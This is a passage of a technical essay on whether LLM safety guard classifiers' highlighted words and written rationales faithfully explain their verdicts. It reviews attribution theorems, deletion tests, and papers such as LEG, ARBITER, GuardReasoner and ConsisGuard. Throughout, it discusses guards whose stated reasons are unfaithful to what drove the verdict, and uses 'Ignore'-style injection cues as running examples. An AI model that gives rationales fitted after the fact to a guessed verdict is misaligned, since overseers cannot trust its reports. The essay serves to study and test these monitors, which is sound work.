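| "kill" in "kill process" | +0.45 | −0.10 |
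| "stab" in "stab or poison" | +0.45 | 0 |
| A word in a guard that simply adds up word scores | +0.45 | −0.45 |

### What the impossibility results establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that something similar holds very generally. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, which have both properties, but not LIME or plain gradients.

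The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising one feature would raise or lower the output, and who sees only the attributions. Such a user can adopt any rule for deciding. The rule's sensitivity is the share of cases of one kind that it detects, and its specificity is the share of cases of the other kind that it correctly leaves alone, both taken at their worst over all the models allowed. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

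specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already achieves equality, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof takes any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, and constructs a model that has both. It does this by keeping the behaviour near the input fixed and changing the model's output elsewhere until the attribution reaches the chosen value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution for a feature even though, near the input, one model's output rises and the other's falls.

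The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The second is that the class of models includes functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. When SHAP works by deleting words, each word has only two values, present or absent, so the theorem does not directly cover it. The +0.45 cases show that the attribution can be inconclusive there too. Integrated gradients applied to the numbers that represent each token fit the first assumption better.

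The result also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is wrong about a particular trained guard. SHAP may well be more reliable on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and how raising or lowering the feature would change the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments give reason to be cautious about using these methods on guards but do not measure how well they work there.

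Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly. This can take many runs. In their example, detecting sensitivity to ten features with a guaranteed success rate of over 90% takes about 20,000. A guard often needs far fewer, since checking whether a prompt would pass without "kill" takes only one more run.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can differ in which of the features they rely on more. If "ignore" and "instructions" almost always occur together in the attacks used for training, one guard may depend mostly on "ignore" and another, equally accurate, on "instructions". A ranking that is faithful to each guard has to change from one to the other, so it can't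 be stable. Declaring the two words tied would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete because it wouldn't order every pair. When an operator retrains a guard, the highlighted words may therefore change even if the verdicts stay the same.

### Guards that quote their own evidence

Islam and Surdeanu say that methods applied after training may give unfaithful explanations, so they built highlighting into their guard, LEG. LEG passes the prompt through an encoder, a network that turns each token into hidden states. Two small classifiers, called heads, both use these hidden states. The verdict head combines them into a single list of numbers and labels the prompt safe or unsafe. The word head uses each token's hidden states to label that token safe or unsafe. A display can highlight the words that the word head labels unsafe.

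The word head needs training examples with word-level labels, but ordinary safety datasets label only whole prompts. Islam and Surdeanu obtained word labels by asking GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each prompt, one about why it is considered safe and the other about why it is considered unsafe, and requesting the responsible words each time. They kept the answers only if both agreed with the dataset's label, even though one question assumed the opposite. For the prompt "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", one answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". They used the overlap, "hack" and "steal personal data", as the label.

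This procedure produced labels for about two thirds of the prompts in the AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix datasets and 86% of those in ToxicChat0124. The remaining prompts were used to train only the verdict. They are probably the harder cases, since GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent answers on them.

GPT-4o-mini chose all these words without any access to LEG. The word head therefore learns which words GPT-4o-mini would pick, while the verdict head learns whether the prompt is unsafe. Training adds up the two heads' errors but never compares their outputs. Islam and Surdeanu argue that the shared encoder keeps the heads aligned. There is some reason to expect this, because both tasks shape the same hidden states, but the verdict head could still give most weight to "Ignore" while the word head highlights "kill".

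ARBITER, a larger guard, writes its evidence as text. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained it from an open language model with eight billion parameters. After a short written deliberation, ARBITER writes a label, followed by a list of phrases copied from the prompt if the label is "unsafe", or only the words "safe prompt" if it is "safe". A language model writes from left to right, so the listed phrases cannot have influenced the label before them. They may still be the right phrases if the same parts of the prompt produced both the label and the list. But the team used LEG's word labels to train ARBITER to write these phrases, so they too imitate GPT-4o-mini's choices.

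### A high score for agreement

On AEGIS2.0, the largest version of LEG scored an F1 of 79.60 for its highlighted words, compared with 45.94 for SHAP and 31.74 for LIME. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their approach gives stronger and more reliable results than explanations computed afterwards. However, the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels. LEG had trained on thousands of such labels, while SHAP and LIME used them only to choose the cut-off for highlighting a word.

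The comparison also involves different guards, because Islam and Surdeanu applied SHAP and LIME to a separate classifier with the same kind of encoder but no word head. If this classifier relied on "Ignore" and SHAP correctly identified that word, SHAP would still score lower wherever GPT-4o-mini had picked "kill".

Another of the paper's baselines gives the clearest sign that the test measures something other than faithfulness. Islam and Surdeanu trained a network only to label words. It scored 69.53, far above SHAP, even though it gave no verdict on the prompt for its highlights to explain.

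Even as a measure of plausibility, the figure depends heavily on which words GPT-4o-mini marks. Islam and Surdeanu asked one human expert to mark the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. The expert and GPT-4o-mini agreed with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of about 0.54 on two datasets and 0.44 on ToxicChat0124. Most of the differences were over where a phrase began or ended, such as "kill" versus "kill someone". The large version of LEG scored 66.11 against the expert's markings on AEGIS2.0.

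### The deletion test

To find out whether a guard depends on the words it highlights, a researcher can delete them and run the guard again. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. Let m(x) be the probability of the model's original verdict on prompt x, let r be the highlighted words, and let x \ r be the prompt without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

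High comprehensiveness means that removing the highlighted words greatly lowers the probability of the verdict. A low sufficiency value is better because it means the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full prompt.

The request about column 3 scored 0.62. Suppose it scores 0.60 without "kill" and 0.10 without "Ignore". Highlighting only "kill" then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02, so the highlight looks irrelevant, while highlighting only "Ignore" gives 0.52. If "Ignore" scores 0.50 on its own, its sufficiency is 0.12.

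When highlights come in order of importance, researchers delete more and more of them and average the results. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a set C of deletion steps, Islam and colleagues define it as

AOPC = (1/|C|) Σ_{c ∈ C} comprehensiveness(c).

Suppose the column 3 request scores 0.08 without either word. A guard that ranks "kill" first and "Ignore" second has comprehensiveness of 0.02 after the first deletion and 0.54 after both, so its AOPC is 0.28. With the order reversed, the values are 0.52 and 0.54, and the AOPC is 0.53. A guard therefore scores higher when it ranks the influential word first. AOPC also depends on how much is deleted at each step. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, while the ARBITER test deletes the first phrase, the first two, the first three and then all of them, so scores from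 the two papers are not comparable.

DeYoung and colleagues reported agreement with human highlights separately from these measures and included a control that ranked the words at random. The table gives their results for two of the seven datasets. The first contains film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative, and the second, FEVER, contains factual claims to check against a text. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the words people highlighted rank above the others. Comprehensiveness is averaged over the five cut-offs.

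| Method | Reviews: agreement | Reviews: comprehensiveness | FEVER: agreement | FEVER: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.235 | 0.037 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.232 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.291 | 0.212 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.244 | 0.034 |

On the reviews, attention agreed best with people, but deleting its top words had less effect than deleting those chosen by gradients or LIME. On FEVER, deleting the words with the most attention had hardly more effect than deleting random ones. Random deletion scored 0.058 on the reviews, so only part of attention's 0.129 is due to its choice of words. These were small models from 2019, so the methods may rank differently on current guards, but tests on those guards still need a random-deletion control.

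### Deleting the words that guards cite

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG by masking the words it most confidently marked as unsafe, then measuring how well it still classified the prompts. The table shows the F1 scores of LEG's large version when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.8 |
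| ToxicChat0124 | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |

On AEGIS2.0, masking three of the words LEG highlighted cut the score by more than half, which suggests that the guard relied on them. The effect is much smaller on WildGuardMix, where F1 with the words masked is 77.68. Even with perfect precision, the guard must still catch at least 63% of the unsafe prompts to reach that score. The three words that LEG marked most confidently were therefore not necessary for the verdict on most unsafe prompts in this dataset.

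F1 is a coarse measure of the effect of masking. If masking lowers a prompt's unsafe probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the prompt is still classified as unsafe at a threshold of 0.5, so F1 does not change. Masking can also correct a false alarm, which raises F1 and partly offsets the drop from verdicts that masking made wrong.

The ARBITER test uses probabilities. Islam and colleagues trained one version of the guard on each of the three datasets and tested each version on all three, giving nine combinations. The mean unsafe probability before any deletion was 0.99. The AOPC ranged from 0.296 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.531. The weakest result again came from training and testing on WildGuardMix, where the mean unsafe probability was still 0.561 after every cited phrase was deleted. Individual scores could be far from this mean. If each were either 0 or 0.99, about 57% of the prompts would still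 be blocked.

There are at least two explanations for the prompts that stay blocked. The guard may have relied on other parts of the text, so that the cited phrases were the wrong ones or only some of the right ones. Or the cited phrases may have been enough to trigger the block, but other phrases were also enough, as with "stab" and "poison". WildGuardMix includes adversarial prompts, and a long story built around a harmful request might well contain several such phrases. The type of prompt is not the only factor, though, because on the same WildGuardMix prompts, the large version of LEG trained on ToxicChat0124 fell from 63.81 to 33.73 after three words were removed.

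A sufficiency score, which neither paper reports, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the cited phrases scored 0.99 by themselves, redundancy would be a reasonable explanation. If they scored 0.20, the guard must have relied on something else as well.

### From a falling score to a faithful explanation

Both papers cite the falling scores as evidence that the highlights are faithful. Islam and Surdeanu write that their test confirms this, and Islam and colleagues write that their results support it. But DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced the measures, wrote that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

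The main difficulty is that deleting harmful words makes a prompt less harmful. Without its labelled phrases, the hacking request becomes "Tell me how to into an account and". Any competent classifier should give this a lower unsafe score, even if an unrelated program chose the phrases. Islam and Surdeanu could replace LEG's word head with their separate word-labelling network, delete the words it picks, and probably see LEG's verdicts weaken similarly. The highlights would then be good guesses about what a working guard responds to. They would be right about LEG to the extent that LEG works well, but they would show only that it responds to harm, which we would expect anyway.

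Deletion also leaves broken sentences, which a guard has rarely seen in training, so part of the fall in scores may come from this damage rather than from the loss of those particular words. A control that deleted the same number of other words at random from each prompt would measure this part. Neither the LEG paper nor the ARBITER paper includes one, in the main text or in the appendices, so readers can't tell how much further the scores fell than they would have after random deletion.

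Deleting random words is too weak a control, because most words in a harmful prompt are harmless and almost any sensible choice of highlights would beat chance. A stricter control deletes the phrases that GPT-4o-mini or a different guard picked in the same prompt. If the guard's score falls as far as it does when its own highlights are deleted, those highlights are no better as evidence about the guard than another model's guess. Another test replaces a highlighted word with an equally harmful paraphrase, such as "end the life of" for "kill". The guard depended on the word itself if the score drops. If the score stays high, the guard responds to the meaning, and highlighting "kill" is right only in that the word expressed that meaning in this prompt.

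Islam and colleagues tested the phrases only on unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe. A plausible reason is most likely to be the real one in these cases, because the guard is working as intended. The test leaves out false alarms. When the version trained on WildGuardMix screened ToxicChat0124, its precision was 56.48%, so about 44% of the prompts it flagged were safe. LEG's masking test covers all kinds of prompts but gives a single F1 score, so the result for false alarms can't be separated out.

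This omission is unfortunate, because false alarms would make the test more informative. A request to kill a Python process contains no harm, so deleting "kill" can't remove any. If deleting it still lowers the score more than deleting another word does, the drop can't be a response to the removal of harm, and the highlight has identified something that this guard got wrong. Islam and Surdeanu had suitable prompts, because they ran LEG on XSTest, the set of safe prompts with dangerous vocabulary. The medium-sized version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 40% of the safe prompts. They scored only the verdicts because XSTest has no reference labels for words, but a deletion test doesn't need such labels.

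## Reasons written before the verdict

ARBITER writes its evidence phrases after its label, so they cannot influence it. Text written before a label can, because a language model's output becomes part of its input. Guards that write a rationale first are usually called reasoning guards, and their developers often present the rationale as the explanation of the verdict. The rationale explains the verdict only if the verdict depends on it and it accurately reports what made the guard favor that verdict. A guard could meet the first condition but not the second.

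### From policy to rationale to verdict

A reasoning guard takes in a policy or a fixed instruction, together with the prompt. For the request about column 3, it might write: "The user mentions killing, but the target is a computer process. Ending a process is routine. No rule applies." It then writes "safe". In symbols,

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r),

where x is the policy and prompt, r the rationale and y the verdict. The last factor contains r, so the rationale can change the verdict. It also contains x, so the guard can compute the verdict straight from the prompt and take nothing from the rationale. The output looks the same either way.

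Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guards of one, three and eight billion parameters to write their reasons before the verdict. Each judges the prompt, the reply and whether the reply is a refusal. The largest wrote about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a similar guard without reasoning, and took 36 milliseconds instead of 14.

GuardReasoner works from a fixed instruction, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guards that anyone can download, lets the operator write the policy and change it without retraining. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and match the reference label for every one. The larger guard succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a bigger general-purpose model. OpenAI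 adds that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

NVIDIA's Nemotron guard makes the rationale optional. Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety* documents a library for running the guard. If the operator turns reasoning on, the library removes the reasoning before parsing the verdict, then returns the guard's whole raw output in a field called `explanation`. With reasoning off, that field contains little more than the verdict. The field's name reflects how the library's developers expect people to use the text, but the software doesn't check whether the text explains anything.

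Writing a rationale also changes the meaning of the guard's score. The probability of "unsafe" right after a rationale depends on that particular rationale. The guard's overall probability is an average over all the rationales it might have written:

p(unsafe | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(unsafe | x, r).

Suppose the guard writes a rationale calling the column 3 request an attack in 60% of runs and then gives a score of 0.99. In the other runs, it calls the request routine and gives a score of 0.01. The average score is about 0.60, but any single run gives a score near 0 or 1. A threshold applied to a single run's score then can't separate doubtful prompts from clear ones.

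Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, measured a drawback of this kind. With thresholds set so that each guard wrongly flagged 1% of safe inputs, a small encoder without reasoning caught 44.8% of the harmful inputs, while a reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1.

### Rationales written for a known answer

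Most safety datasets contain labels but no reasons, so developers have a stronger "teacher" model write the reasons. For GuardReasoner, Liu, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt and reply along with the correct labels, and asked for small reasoning steps consistent with the conclusion. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps in total.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used a similar procedure at NVIDIA, with the open model DeepSeek-R1 as teacher. They gave it the labels and told it not to mention them in its rationales. Some of the 100 rationales they read mentioned the labels anyway, so they added filters for such leaks, as well as for repetition and rambling. The filters remove visible signs that the teacher knew the answer, but the remaining rationales were still written to justify a verdict it had been given.

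For example, suppose a dataset mislabels the column 3 request as unsafe. The teacher, told that the request is harmful, might write that it interferes with a running computer system and breaks the rule on cyber abuse. The guard would then learn from this tidy argument for a wrong label as it would from any other example.

The guard doesn't receive the label at run time, but it was trained to predict every word of rationales that argue for a known verdict, often from the first sentence. Such a first sentence is easier to predict if the guard has already inferred the verdict from the prompt, so this training probably encourages it to predict the verdict before writing the rationale. In the same examples, the label almost always agrees with the rationale before it, so the guard also learns to base its final label on the rationale.

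A guard could first predict "unsafe" because the prompt opens with "Ignore", then generate an argument about computer abuse to fit that prediction, and then output "unsafe" because of the argument. Changing the argument would change the verdict, so the argument would be a cause of it, but it would still be unfaithful because it leaves out the effect of "Ignore". Detecting such omissions requires a planted-cue test, in which the tester knows what influenced the guard.

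GuardReasoner has a second training stage that avoids part of the problem, because the guard writes its own rationales without seeing the label. Liu, Gao and colleagues had the trained guard write several rationales and verdicts for each example, and kept the examples on which some verdicts were right and some wrong. They then trained the guard to prefer outputs with correct verdicts to outputs with incorrect ones, giving more weight to examples with more errors. But the preference depends only on the verdict, so the guard is also trained to imitate rationales that reach the correct verdict for a bad reason.

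OpenAI says it did not directly optimize the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard. That helps because training that grades the wording of a rationale can teach a guard to write whatever the grader likes. But OpenAI also warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the guard was given. For example, a rationale might cite a ban on discussing weapons when the operator's policy permits questions about hunting rifles. The operator can't tell from the text alone whether the rationale faithfully shows that the guard fell back on some other policy or is a stray remark that had no effect on the verdict.

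Teacher-made rationales can still be useful to people. Liu, Gao and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel test examples on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the dataset's label, showing them the guard's prediction and reasoning. After these corrections, the largest guard's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the annotators reviewed only the guard's apparent errors, so their changes could hardly lower its score. Persuasive rationales may also have led them to change some correct labels. The team concedes that this kind of agreement is a crude proxy for explainability, and that they did not fully explore whether the guard's reasoning matches its predictions.

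### Equal accuracy without reasons

If rationales improved guards' verdicts, that would be some evidence that the guards use them. Na tested whether rationales improve verdicts by training the same one-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways on GuardReasoner's data, with the same optimizer and schedule. One version learned to write the rationale and then the labels, and the other learned to write only the labels. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Scores varied by up to 0.4 between runs, so the difference is too small to show that either version is better.

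Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that can't generate text. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the published one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, and used roughly a hundredth of the compute. As Na acknowledges, the encoder also has a newer design and different pretraining. Comparing the two Llama versions is therefore a fairer test.

This result conflicts with GuardReasoner's own comparison, in which rationales helped a great deal.

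| Training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one dataset | 74.32 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.71 | 67.48 |
| Rationales and labels, all four datasets | 81.01 | 83.34 |

The middle row, the baseline for the claim that reasoning helps, looks unreliable. The larger model did worse than the smaller one, and adding three datasets lowered its score by more than 11 points. Something other than the lack of rationales probably hurt the baseline's performance. Na's label-only model, built on the same one-billion-parameter base with nearly the same examples, scored almost seven points higher than its counterpart in the table.

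Islam and colleagues, who developed ARBITER, found something similar to Na but interpret it differently. They trained one base model with and without a simple rationale, using the same nine combinations of training and test data as in their deletion test. With the ordinary training method, the rationale lowered F1 in all nine, by 0.2 to 28.6 points. They attribute this to the method, which averages errors over all tokens, so a one-word label counts for little beside a long rationale. When they averaged the errors for each part of the output separately, their full reasoning guard beat the original guard without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. However, they did not train a guard without reasoning by the new method, which might have improved it too, because its output also contains a label, evidence phrases and formatting.

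Na compared two guards that were trained separately, so their equal accuracy is weaker evidence about explanation than it may seem. A guard trained to write rationales may rely on them even if another guard does equally well without them. The two guards may also disagree on individual prompts. If each were wrong on 15% of prompts, they could disagree on as many as 30%.

### Early leanings and stable verdicts

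Na therefore also looked at how a reasoning guard behaves while it writes its rationale. In one test, Na had the guard write new rationales for the same inputs and took a majority vote of the resulting verdicts, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. In another, Na trained a linear probe on the guard's hidden states at the verdict, then applied it to hidden states from earlier in the rationale. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the rationale, and that the rationale only justifies that verdict.

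The resampling result fits both that conclusion and its opposite, because sound reasoning from the same facts also gives the same answer. Someone who adds 38 and 47 on paper ten times should get 85 every time, and we wouldn't infer that they ignored their working. If anything, the 5.08% counts slightly against Na, because a guard that ignored its rationales would hardly ever change its verdict when they changed.

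A majority vote also hides some of the variation. Suppose a guard first calls a prompt unsafe, and six of ten new rationales also end in "unsafe". The majority verdict is unchanged, even though four rationales ended in "safe". Sreedhar and colleagues drew four outputs per prompt from one of their own guards and found that all four were correct for 85% of the training prompts. The remaining 15% include prompts that the guard got wrong every time, so at most 15% had mixed verdicts. Still, both studies suggest that only a minority of verdicts change with the rationale, and that these are probably the close calls, where someone reviewing a blocked prompt most needs a reliable reason.

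The probe result has a similar weakness, because a lean that a probe detects early may still change. The guard might start the column 3 request leaning towards "unsafe", write in its second sentence that the target is a process, and end with "safe". On most prompts the rationale would contain nothing to overturn the lean, so the probe's reading would stay the same even though the guard was using what it wrote.

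The figure of 0.67 is also low for a verdict that is supposed to be settled, since Na's own results show that this kind of guard is usually close to certain when it writes its verdict. If the probe reads only 0.67 at that moment, it misses much of what makes the guard certain, and the missing part could build up while the guard writes. A probe might also respond mainly to the subject of the text. Hidden states for a passage about weapons may contain "weapons" throughout, whether or not the guard has decided that the request breaks a rule.

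Na also offers a theoretical argument. The guard writes the rationale from the prompt, so the rationale contains no information about the correct label that the prompt lacks. The rationale may still make the label easier to compute, just as writing down the carried digits makes a long sum easier without adding information. Na accepts this and bases the case on the measurements.

A more direct test is to stop the guard just before the verdict, replace its rationale with one supporting the opposite verdict, and read the new score. The table shows invented results for two guards that normally pass the column 3 request.

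| Text before the verdict | Guard A: unsafe score | Guard B: unsafe score |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's own rationale, arguing for "safe" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Another of its own rationales, also arguing for "safe" | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| An inserted rationale, arguing for "unsafe" | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Resampling covers only the first two rows, where the guards look alike. The third row shows that A's verdict depends on the rationale, while B's hardly does. Na's paper does not report this test, so its finding that verdicts are stable does not establish whether the guard is more like A or B.

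When replacing a rationale, the engineer should cut any final sentence that states the verdict, such as "so this request is harmful", because guard A may simply copy it. The inserted text should also resemble what the guard normally writes, since unusual text may itself cause unusual behaviour. For prompts with mixed verdicts, the guard has already written suitable rationales on both sides, and the engineer can swap them. For other prompts, ARBITER is a convenient starting point because it writes a short argument for each side before weighing them.

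Even a clear result like guard A's shows only that the verdict follows the rationale, not why the guard wrote that rationale. The guard that guesses from the word "Ignore" and then argues about computer abuse would behave exactly like guard A.

### Fewer examples and unfamiliar policies

Sreedhar and colleagues give the best reasons to think that rationales contribute to a classifier's verdicts. They trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuardMix and tested them on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies absent from their training data. They trained one version on an equal mix of examples with and without rationales, using a marker in the input to distinguish the two, so an operator can switch its reasoning on or off.

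| Version | Standard benchmarks (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, all examples | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Rationales, all examples | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Rationales, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| One-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Mixed training, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixed training, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

A guard trained with rationales did as well on 5,000 examples as on the full set of more than 80,000. The team says this makes it more data-efficient than guards without reasoning. But the team didn't train a label-only guard on small subsets, so these results don't show how one would have done with the same 5,000 examples. Na's encoder, which learns only from labels, came within about 1.5 points of its full-data score with a quarter of the data. A rationale from DeepSeek-R1 also carries far more of the teacher model's knowledge than a single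 label does. The guard may therefore need fewer examples because rationales are good training material, not because it reasons its way to verdicts when in use.

The mixed version supports this reading for the standard benchmarks. It did as well with its reasoning off as with it on, and better than the guard trained without rationales, so any gain from rationales came during training. Na found no such gain, though with a much smaller model and a training method that adjusts only a small share of the model's weights.

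The results were different for custom policies, which the team tested with two datasets. DynaGuardrail covers rules such as bans on tax or financial advice, and CoSA (Controllable Safety Alignment) covers special settings, such as a game that permits slurs or a legal office that handles graphic descriptions. These policies can contradict what the guard learned in training. On CoSA, the mixed version scored 0.832 with reasoning off and 0.865 with it on. The same trained network produced both scores, so differences in training can't explain the gap. The gap is fairly convincing because the scores with reasoning on varied by about 0.011 between runs.

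A repeat with a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, gave mixed results. Turning reasoning on raised the CoSA score from 0.797 to 0.842 but lowered the DynaGuardrail score from 0.865 to 0.829, so the overall average barely changed. This is disappointing for accuracy, but it is quite strong evidence that reasoning affects verdicts, since the verdicts must have changed on a fair number of prompts in both test sets.

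The verdicts may have changed for reasons other than the rationale's content. The marker that turns reasoning on is part of the input, and every extra token gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is. Some models do their extra computation in hidden states, without writing anything. Running the replacement test on the CoSA prompts could help separate these effects. If a rationale that misapplied the policy changed the verdict to match, the content would matter.

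These findings may be compatible with Na's. Na's benchmarks test for familiar kinds of harm, and Na expects reasoning to help where policies take several steps to apply or combine rules. A guard may well recognise a routine request for a bomb recipe as dangerous at once, so that the rationale it writes has little effect on the verdict. Under an unfamiliar policy that allows graphic descriptions in court documents but forbids them elsewhere, the guard may work out which rule applies as it writes the steps. Its rationales could then be more faithful in the second case than in the first.

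### When the rationale and the verdict disagree

A guard's verdict sometimes contradicts its rationale. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", as when a guard writes that the user wants help to kill a man and then lets the request through. In over-enforcement, the rationale finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe", as when a guard writes that ending a computer process is routine and then blocks the request.

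When a guard's rationale contradicts its verdict, something other than the stated reasons probably decided the verdict. Agreement is less informative because it can arise in many ways, including when the guard writes a rationale to fit a guess. An operator could send contradictory outputs to a human reviewer, since Wang and colleagues found that guards were less accurate on inputs where their rationales and verdicts fitted together poorly.

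ConsisGuard is their attempt to train such contradictions away. It treats a verdict as the end of a chain: the policy should support the rationale, and the rationale should support the verdict. A language model acts as judge and scores each link. The policy grounding score measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the input. The decision entailment score measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The overall score is a weighted average,

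S = λ × S_grounding + (1 − λ) × S_entailment,

where λ sets the balance. An average can hide a serious fault. With equal weights, a rationale that earns 9 out of 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment gets 5.5 overall, although its verdict is the reverse of what it argued. Wang and colleagues therefore use the entailment score alone to identify under- and over-enforcement.

This kind of consistency can be far from faithfulness. Under its instructions, the judge takes off three points when a guard calls something harmful only because of a single neutral word. That rule is sensible for spotting bad decisions, but it can penalize an honest rationale. If the guard really did block the column 3 request because of "Ignore", a rationale that gave this reason would lose three points, while an invented argument about computer abuse could score higher.

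This matters because the scores also select the training data. As with GuardReasoner, a teacher model receives the correct verdict and writes a rationale for it. Wang and colleagues then discard examples whose overall score falls below a threshold and train the guard on the rest. Training on rationales that look well grounded and lead smoothly to their verdicts is a good way to make the guard's output consistent.

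They recognise that a guard could learn to write such rationales while still choosing its verdicts by some other route, so they add a second stage that works on the guard's internal components. Using causal tracing, a method that disturbs internal values and observes the effect on the output, they pick out the attention heads most involved in writing the rationale and those most involved in choosing the verdict. An attention head is a small part of a layer that moves information between tokens. They add up the average activity of each group to get two vectors, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict. Training then pulls both towards reference vectors, marked with a star, which come from examples with high consistency scores:

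L = ‖v_R − v_R\*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y\*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y\* − v_R\*)‖².

The last term is meant to preserve the relation between the two vectors, and η sets its weight. It is zero whenever the other two terms are zero, so it mostly reinforces them rather than adding a new requirement. The formula does not measure whether a different rationale would have led to a different verdict. The training makes the guard's internal activity resemble its activity on consistent examples, but whether that makes the verdict depend on the reasons is an open question.

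On prompts, the second stage raised the seven-billion-parameter guard's consistency score from 9.11 to 9.39 out of 10 and its F1 from 81.10 to 81.58. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the stage with preference training, which teaches a guard to favour better outputs over worse ones without directly adjusting its internal components. In that comparison, preference training had a higher consistency score than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1, at 80.69. They report that preference training improves surface consistency but is less effective at aligning the internal components.

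If they are right, a guard can get better at sounding consistent without a matching change in how it works, and a reader of its output could not tell. But the evidence for this is thin. The table that compares the two methods contains no figures for the internal measure, and ConsisGuard trains directly on the vectors behind that measure, so we would expect it to do well there. The difference in visible consistency, 9.65 against 9.36, is also small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. The same base model, before any of this training, scores 8.02 in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, which is a wider gap.

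ARBITER's contradictions are easier to trace because it writes its reasoning in fixed parts. It writes a brief argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a deliberation that should choose between them. It then names the winner in one word and gives the label. Islam and colleagues had two annotators read the reasoning for 200 test prompts, half of them safe. The deliberation matched the final label in about 85% of cases, and the one-word winner matched it in 99.5%. So in most of the contradictions, the deliberation favors one side and the next word names the other.

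The way ARBITER learned to deliberate may be partly responsible. Islam and colleagues object to teachers that are given the answer, because this encourages reasoning in support of a decision already made. They had the base model write arguments and deliberations without the label, then added the correct winner and label to each training example. When the base model's deliberation favoured the wrong side, the example contained reasoning for one verdict followed by the other verdict. An extra part of the training pulls the deliberation towards the correct side, but the wording of the reasoning has only a tenth of the weight of the label. Deliberations are also limited to 40 tokens, so some may end without choosing a side. The annotators judged that at least one part of the reasoning did not serve its purpose in about 15% of cases.

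When a teacher model is given the correct verdict, it writes a rationale that agrees with the verdict but works backwards from it. A model that has to reason its way to a verdict is sometimes wrong. Keeping only the attempts that reach the correct verdict, as GuardReasoner's second stage does, avoids both problems but doesn't check whether the reasons were good.

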